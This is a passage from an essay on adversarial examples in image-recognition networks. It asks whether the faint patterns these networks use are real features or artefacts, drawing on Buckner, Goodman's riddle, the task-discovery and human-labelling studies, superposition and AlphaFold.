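Later work has supported this experiment better than the first. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments. Networks trained on the seemingly mislabelled pictures could again classify ordinary ones. But a network trained on the rebuilt, supposedly robust pictures classified only 2.0 per cent of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained directly against attacks.

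People chose the classes in all these experiments, so the networks found new signs for recognising human categories, not new categories. Just as two peoples can recognise mallards by different signs, a network can identify dogs by patterns we cannot see and still share our category of dogs, at least for unaltered photographs.

### Real features and artefacts

Buckner argues that these results reopen Goodman's riddle. Quine had answered it by saying that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that suits their world. That gives us a reason to trust our own predicates, but it does not show that others would fail. Networks may have found a different starting point for science, which might even lead to more progress on problems that never mattered to our ancestors.

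The second experiment shows that the patterns are not all noise. Buckner warns that they may still be artefacts, introduced by the method of recording or processing, rather than features of dogs and ships. He leaves three possibilities open. A pattern may be a real feature that people cannot perceive, like the contrasts in some birds' plumage that only animals with an extra type of colour receptor can see. It may be an artefact that only misleads, or one that is useful for prediction, such as a lens flare. A flare in a photograph indicates the position and brightness of a light source, but its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light.

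Buckner's best example comes from his own experience. When he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance of vision that he had nowhere else. The aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, although it was not a feature of the forest.

He suggests three ways to tell artefacts from real features:

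- Trace which design choices produce a feature, as engineers did when they found the cause of checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images.
- Check whether the feature turns up when very different methods analyse the same data.
- Change the feature and see whether anything else changes. Medicine might remove the aura, but it would leave the forest as it was.

The second test can miss a common type of error. If most photographs of ships came from websites that compressed images in the same way, networks of every design could learn to identify ships by the compression marks, which are a real feature of the photographs but not of ships.

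### Learners with other objectives

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect applied Buckner's second test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They used the 2019 method to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on each version with four objectives. One objective was to predict labels. The other three, which needed no labels, were to match two altered copies of the same picture, fill in missing patches, and remove added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's representations and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained for the same objective on the original photographs.

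The lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for the robust pictures and 0.31 for the non-robust ones, although the two versions had done almost equally well in 2019, when the only objective was predicting labels. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks with different objectives, even when their designs were the same. Li and colleagues concluded that the non-robust features are shortcuts that serve one objective.

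This is good evidence that the patterns are not useful for many purposes, as the category of neurons is for scientists who study quite different animals. It is weaker evidence that the patterns are unreal, because a network that fills in missing patches does well if it gets the large shapes and colours right. It would gain little from very faint patterns even if they were real features of dogs.

### Labellings that nobody uses

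In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) searched for ways of dividing pictures into two groups without starting from human classes. They scored each labelling by training two networks on it from different random starting points and measuring how often the networks agreed about new pictures. With random labels, the networks agreed only about half the time. They agreed much more often when the labels divided CIFAR-10's ten human classes into two groups of five. The search found a set of 32 labellings that differed from one another and scored about 0.85, similar to the human ones.

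Some of these labellings seemed to depend on colour, with blue skies and seas on one side and orange pictures on the other. The researchers did not expect people to be able to interpret them all, and they showed why with a made-up rule that gives a picture the label 1 if one particular pixel is greener than a threshold. A network learned the rule from examples and applied it to new pictures with 96 per cent accuracy, and did almost as well when every other pixel was random noise. A person looking at the same examples would probably see no pattern.

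Such rules are easy to find. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which allows 3,072 such rules, many of them similar, compared with only 126 ways to divide the ten human classes into two groups of five. But a category that a network can learn to apply may still be useless for induction. Someone who knows that one pixel is green can guess the colour of its neighbours and little else. The rule is like the unrelated fifth property in the discussion of category utility, which predicted only itself. Sorting by overall colour is somewhat better, since a mostly blue picture is more likely to show a ship or an aeroplane.

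Atanov and colleagues also tested what networks do when a human labelling and a discovered one fit the evidence equally well. They trained networks only on pictures where the two labellings agreed, then tested them on pictures where the labellings disagreed. The networks tended to follow whichever labelling had the higher agreement score, which was often not the human one. In a similar test with photographs of faces that people had labelled as blond or not, accuracy fell from 94 to 42 per cent. The rival labelling came from an untrained network with random weights. Networks therefore have something like Goodman's entrenched predicates, but these come from the networks' design rather than from a record of past predictions.

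Agreement scores for human labellings were closely correlated across two network designs (0.8). The correlation fell to 0.17 when the researchers included labellings discovered with one of the designs. Human labellings seem to suit different types of network, while many of the discovered ones seem to suit only the type that produced them.

### Why human labellings stand out

Gadetsky and Brbić (2023), in *The Pursuit of Human Labeling*, used this difference to look for human categories without any labels. They took two networks already trained to represent pictures and searched for a division of the pictures into classes that a linear classifier could learn and extend to new pictures, whichever network's representations it used. On CIFAR-10, the better a division met this test, the closer it was to the human one, with a correlation of 0.93. Their best version put about 89 per cent of the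 pictures in the right class, nearly matching a linear classifier trained on the correct labels.

This is consistent with the earlier search, which found many labellings that suit one design but that nobody uses. The human labelling ranks near the top when a labelling has to suit two separately trained networks, as we should expect if human categories match clusters that many learners can detect.

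However, the researchers told the program how many classes to find and treated their relative sizes as known. CIFAR-10's creators had also chosen ten clearly different classes, so the collection contains few borderline cases. With a thousand classes from ImageNet, accuracy was only 51 per cent, though this was higher than with earlier methods.

On a related collection with twenty broader groups, the program was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for a classifier trained on labels. Part of that gap may come from the human groups. Two of them are "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2", with buses in the first and streetcars in the second, a division that an independent learner has no reason to reproduce.

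The networks were not fully independent of people either. Some versions of the method used a network trained on human labels or captions. The best results came from DINOv2, which was trained without them. But Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that learning without labels still involves human supervision, because people choose the pictures and the training objective. DINOv2's developers gathered many of its pictures by searching for ones similar to those in existing collections such as ImageNet, which people had organised by category.

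The training objective can matter as much as the pictures. Many networks learn without labels by treating a photograph and a recoloured copy as the same thing, so their designers have already decided that colour matters less than shape. When Atanov and colleagues repeated their search with representations trained this way, the labellings they found were closer to human ones, and one separated vehicles from other things. Some of the agreement between networks and people therefore comes from choices people made before training.

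### Work since 2025

Recent work has mostly divided adversarial examples into types instead of defending a single explanation. To test whether an altered picture exploited a pattern in the data, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting points. If the picture also changed these networks' answers, the alteration probably used a pattern in the data that the networks shared. If it fooled only the original network, they called it an adversarial bug. A sizeable share of the smallest alterations were bugs, but most alterations above a certain size used shared patterns.

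The two types also behaved differently when the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95 per cent of the time. Examples designed not to fool other networks kept theirs only 4 per cent of the time and went back to the correct label 86 per cent of the time. The researchers think the two types are probably the ends of a spectrum.

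Another possible cause of adversarial examples is the way networks store what they have learned. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, but the features then interfere with one another. If a network stores three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, raising the reading for one by 1 lowers the readings for the other two by 0.5 each. An attacker can therefore change the reading for one feature by altering unrelated ones. The experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggest that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that networks trained on similar data develop similar interference, which would explain why the same pictures fool many networks.

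On this account, some of what different networks share is an artefact in Buckner's sense, so agreement between networks is not always evidence that they have found the same structure in the world. But interference does not obviously explain why networks trained on mislabelled pictures could recognise ordinary ones, because that requires the patterns to occur in unaltered photographs too.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding from everyday photographs to medical images, where the non-robust features look like noise to people and the robust ones correspond better to anatomy. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features can also mislead networks about unaltered natural images. If they often do, they are less useful for prediction than the 2019 results suggested.

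There is now strong evidence that networks can use predictive patterns that people do not notice. Researchers still disagree about how many adversarial examples depend on these patterns and whether the patterns are properties of the things pictured.

### Clusters or single cues?

The patterns could support a category of their own only if they formed a cluster that some cause sustained. The green-pixel rule is a single cue, so it isn't a cluster. The 100 faint readings do cluster, because they all depend on whether the animal is a dog or a cat, but people already make that distinction. The readings are also weak grounds for induction, since someone who knows that a picture shows a dog can correctly predict whether a given reading will be positive only 58 per cent of the time.

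A predictive category that humans lack would be a group of things that share many properties but that people have never put together. Some groups of people have lacked categories that others had, as when botanists missed a species of grass that the Irula recognised. None of the experiments with networks found anything comparable, but they were not well designed to do so. The researchers searched collections of things that people already had names for, and scored labellings only by how well networks could learn them. A better test would group animals by a labelling that a network had found and check whether the groups differed in something the pictures do not show, such as diet or lifespan.

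Buckner's most promising case is protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins much better than the models scientists had designed by hand. He speculates that its success may depend on "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns along the whole protein chain that people cannot grasp. AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements of protein shapes, not from human judgments about which proteins are alike, so these patterns would be more likely than those in photographs to be features of the things themselves. If biochemists could alter a fingerprint and get the fold they had predicted, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint was not an artefact.

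Even then, people might not lack the category for long. They cannot see ultraviolet markings on feathers, but they can photograph them, and anyone can understand the green-pixel rule once someone states it. If a fingerprint had no short description, biochemists could still use the category by relying on the network to identify its member proteins, as patients use the names of diseases that only a doctor can diagnose.
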